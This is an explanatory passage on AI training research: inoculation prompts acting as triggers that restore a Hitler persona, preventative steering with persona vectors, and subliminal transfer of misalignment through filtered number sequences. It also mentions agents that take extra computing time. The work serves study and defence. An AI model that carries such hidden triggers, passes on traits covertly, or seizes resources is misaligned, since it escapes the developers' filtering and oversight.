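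Inoculation prompts can become cues for the behavior they were meant to suppress. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that fitted Hitler's biography, along with many ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of responses when a question used the formatting of those answers. When an inoculation prompt during training told the model to adopt an unexpected character, it almost never claimed to be Hitler in most runs tested without a system prompt. Restoring the inoculation prompt during testing raised the rate to nearly 100%. Some prompts with the opposite meaning, such as an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back.

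These experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples, whereas Anthropic used inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers, and that difference seems to help. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. With the exact prompt restored, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Prompts with a similar form but a harmless or opposite meaning no longer caused any misalignment. Qwen3-32B did not benefit in the same way in a related test, so training a model on its own answers doesn't reliably help.

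### Supplying the trait from outside

Inoculation explains an unwanted behaviour in words, whereas *preventative steering* uses activations. In the work on persona vectors, researchers added the vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning a model on data that would normally teach it that trait, then removed the vector when training ended. Steering at run time instead subtracts the vector from a finished model.

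It may seem strange to make a model more sycophantic in order to stop it from learning sycophancy. A toy calculation shows why it can work. Suppose that the training examples call for a trait of strength s, the steering supplies α, and the weights supply w. Training tries to reduce

loss = ½(w + α − s)²

The loss is lowest when w = s − α. If s is 4 and there is no steering, the weights learn all 4. If the steering supplies 3, the weights learn only 1, which is all that remains when the steering stops. At a steering strength of 4, the weights learn 0. At 6, they would learn −2, which would push the finished model away from the trait.

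Real networks are less tidy, but the researchers saw the same general effect with malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts. With preventative steering, models acquired less of the trait, and their scores on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge stayed close to those of models fine-tuned without steering. Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning lowered those scores more. However, a general-knowledge test can't show whether a model also learned less of what its developers wanted to teach.

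Another drawback is that steering towards sycophancy during reinforcement learning may fill the training data with sycophantic answers. Jose and Stastny warn that intervening in prompts or activations can distort the answers a model learns from and speed up reward hacking. Developers also have to know which trait to supply. If they supply the wrong one, training could still build the trait they missed into the weights.

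### A preference hidden in numbers

OpenAI removed creature words from its training data, but a preference can pass from one model to another through data that never mentions it. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*.

Researchers told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't a plain sequence of numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student started as a copy of the same model, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, it chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before training.

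More serious traits also passed through numbers. When the teacher was a misaligned model, the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of some open questions, while the original model gave none. Putting the sequences in a model's prompt did not have the same effect as training on them, which suggests that the numbers contained no message a careful reader could decode.

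The effect generally required the teacher and student to start from the same model. For example, numbers generated by a version of GPT-4.1 nano could change another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not a Qwen model. A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters.

Suppose that learning to like owls changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d. For some unrelated input, let g be the gradient of the model's output with respect to its weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g·d. Training the student to match the teacher changes its weights by

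Δ = η(g·d)g

where η is the size of the training step. The amount of this change that lies in the teacher's direction depends on

Δ·d = η(g·d)²

A square can't be negative, so a small enough step never takes the student away from the direction the teacher moved, whatever the input is about. Suppose a model has two weights, d is (3, 1) and g is (1, 2). The outputs then differ by 5, and the student's weights change in proportion to (5, 10). If the first weight makes the model like owls, training on numbers has increased that weight.

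If the student starts with different weights, its output differs from the teacher's for many other reasons, and its gradient differs too. The two factors no longer form a square, so nothing guarantees that matching the numbers will bring the student closer to liking owls. The calculation gives the direction of the change but not its size, and real fine-tuning takes many steps, so only experiments can show how much of a trait the student picks up.

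Filtering training data by topic can still keep a model from learning facts, as it did with hazardous biology. It is less reliable at removing a disposition when a closely related model wrote the data. If a model that often mentions goblins writes a thousand answers, deleting the ones with goblins leaves others by the same model, and a successor that shares its starting point might pick up some of the habit from them. No published evidence shows that this happened at OpenAI, where the visible creature words and the reward are enough to explain the habit.

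Developers who suspect such a transfer could replace the data instead of filtering it, using answers from people, from a model with a different starting point, or from a version of the same model that never acquired the trait. They would still need to test for the trait after training, because a search of the text might find no sign of it.

### Sources that are hard to find or remove

OpenAI was in an unusually good position to find the cause. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, most of them came from one personality, and the company could inspect its own rewards and training data. It still took about four months from the first clear sign to find the cause. By then, GPT-5.4 had launched and the next model was already in training. A company that rents a model from another developer can measure what the model does but usually can't examine the training that produced it.

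An unwanted motive may also have several sources. The Nerdy prompt, the reward and the reused answers all contributed to the goblin mentions. By the counts for GPT-5.4, replacing every Nerdy response with an ordinary one would have left about a third of them. Removing the reward as well would not have removed the creature words already in the fine-tuning data. Developers have to change one source, measure how much of the behavior remains, and look for other sources. A good result on ordinary questions may only mean that those questions lacked the cue that triggers the behavior.

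Other motives come from the task, so repairing the training data would not remove them. The warehouse operator had to change the score. If an agent seeks more computing time because it has a long calculation to finish, its operator could provide enough at the start and make it easier to ask for more than to take it.
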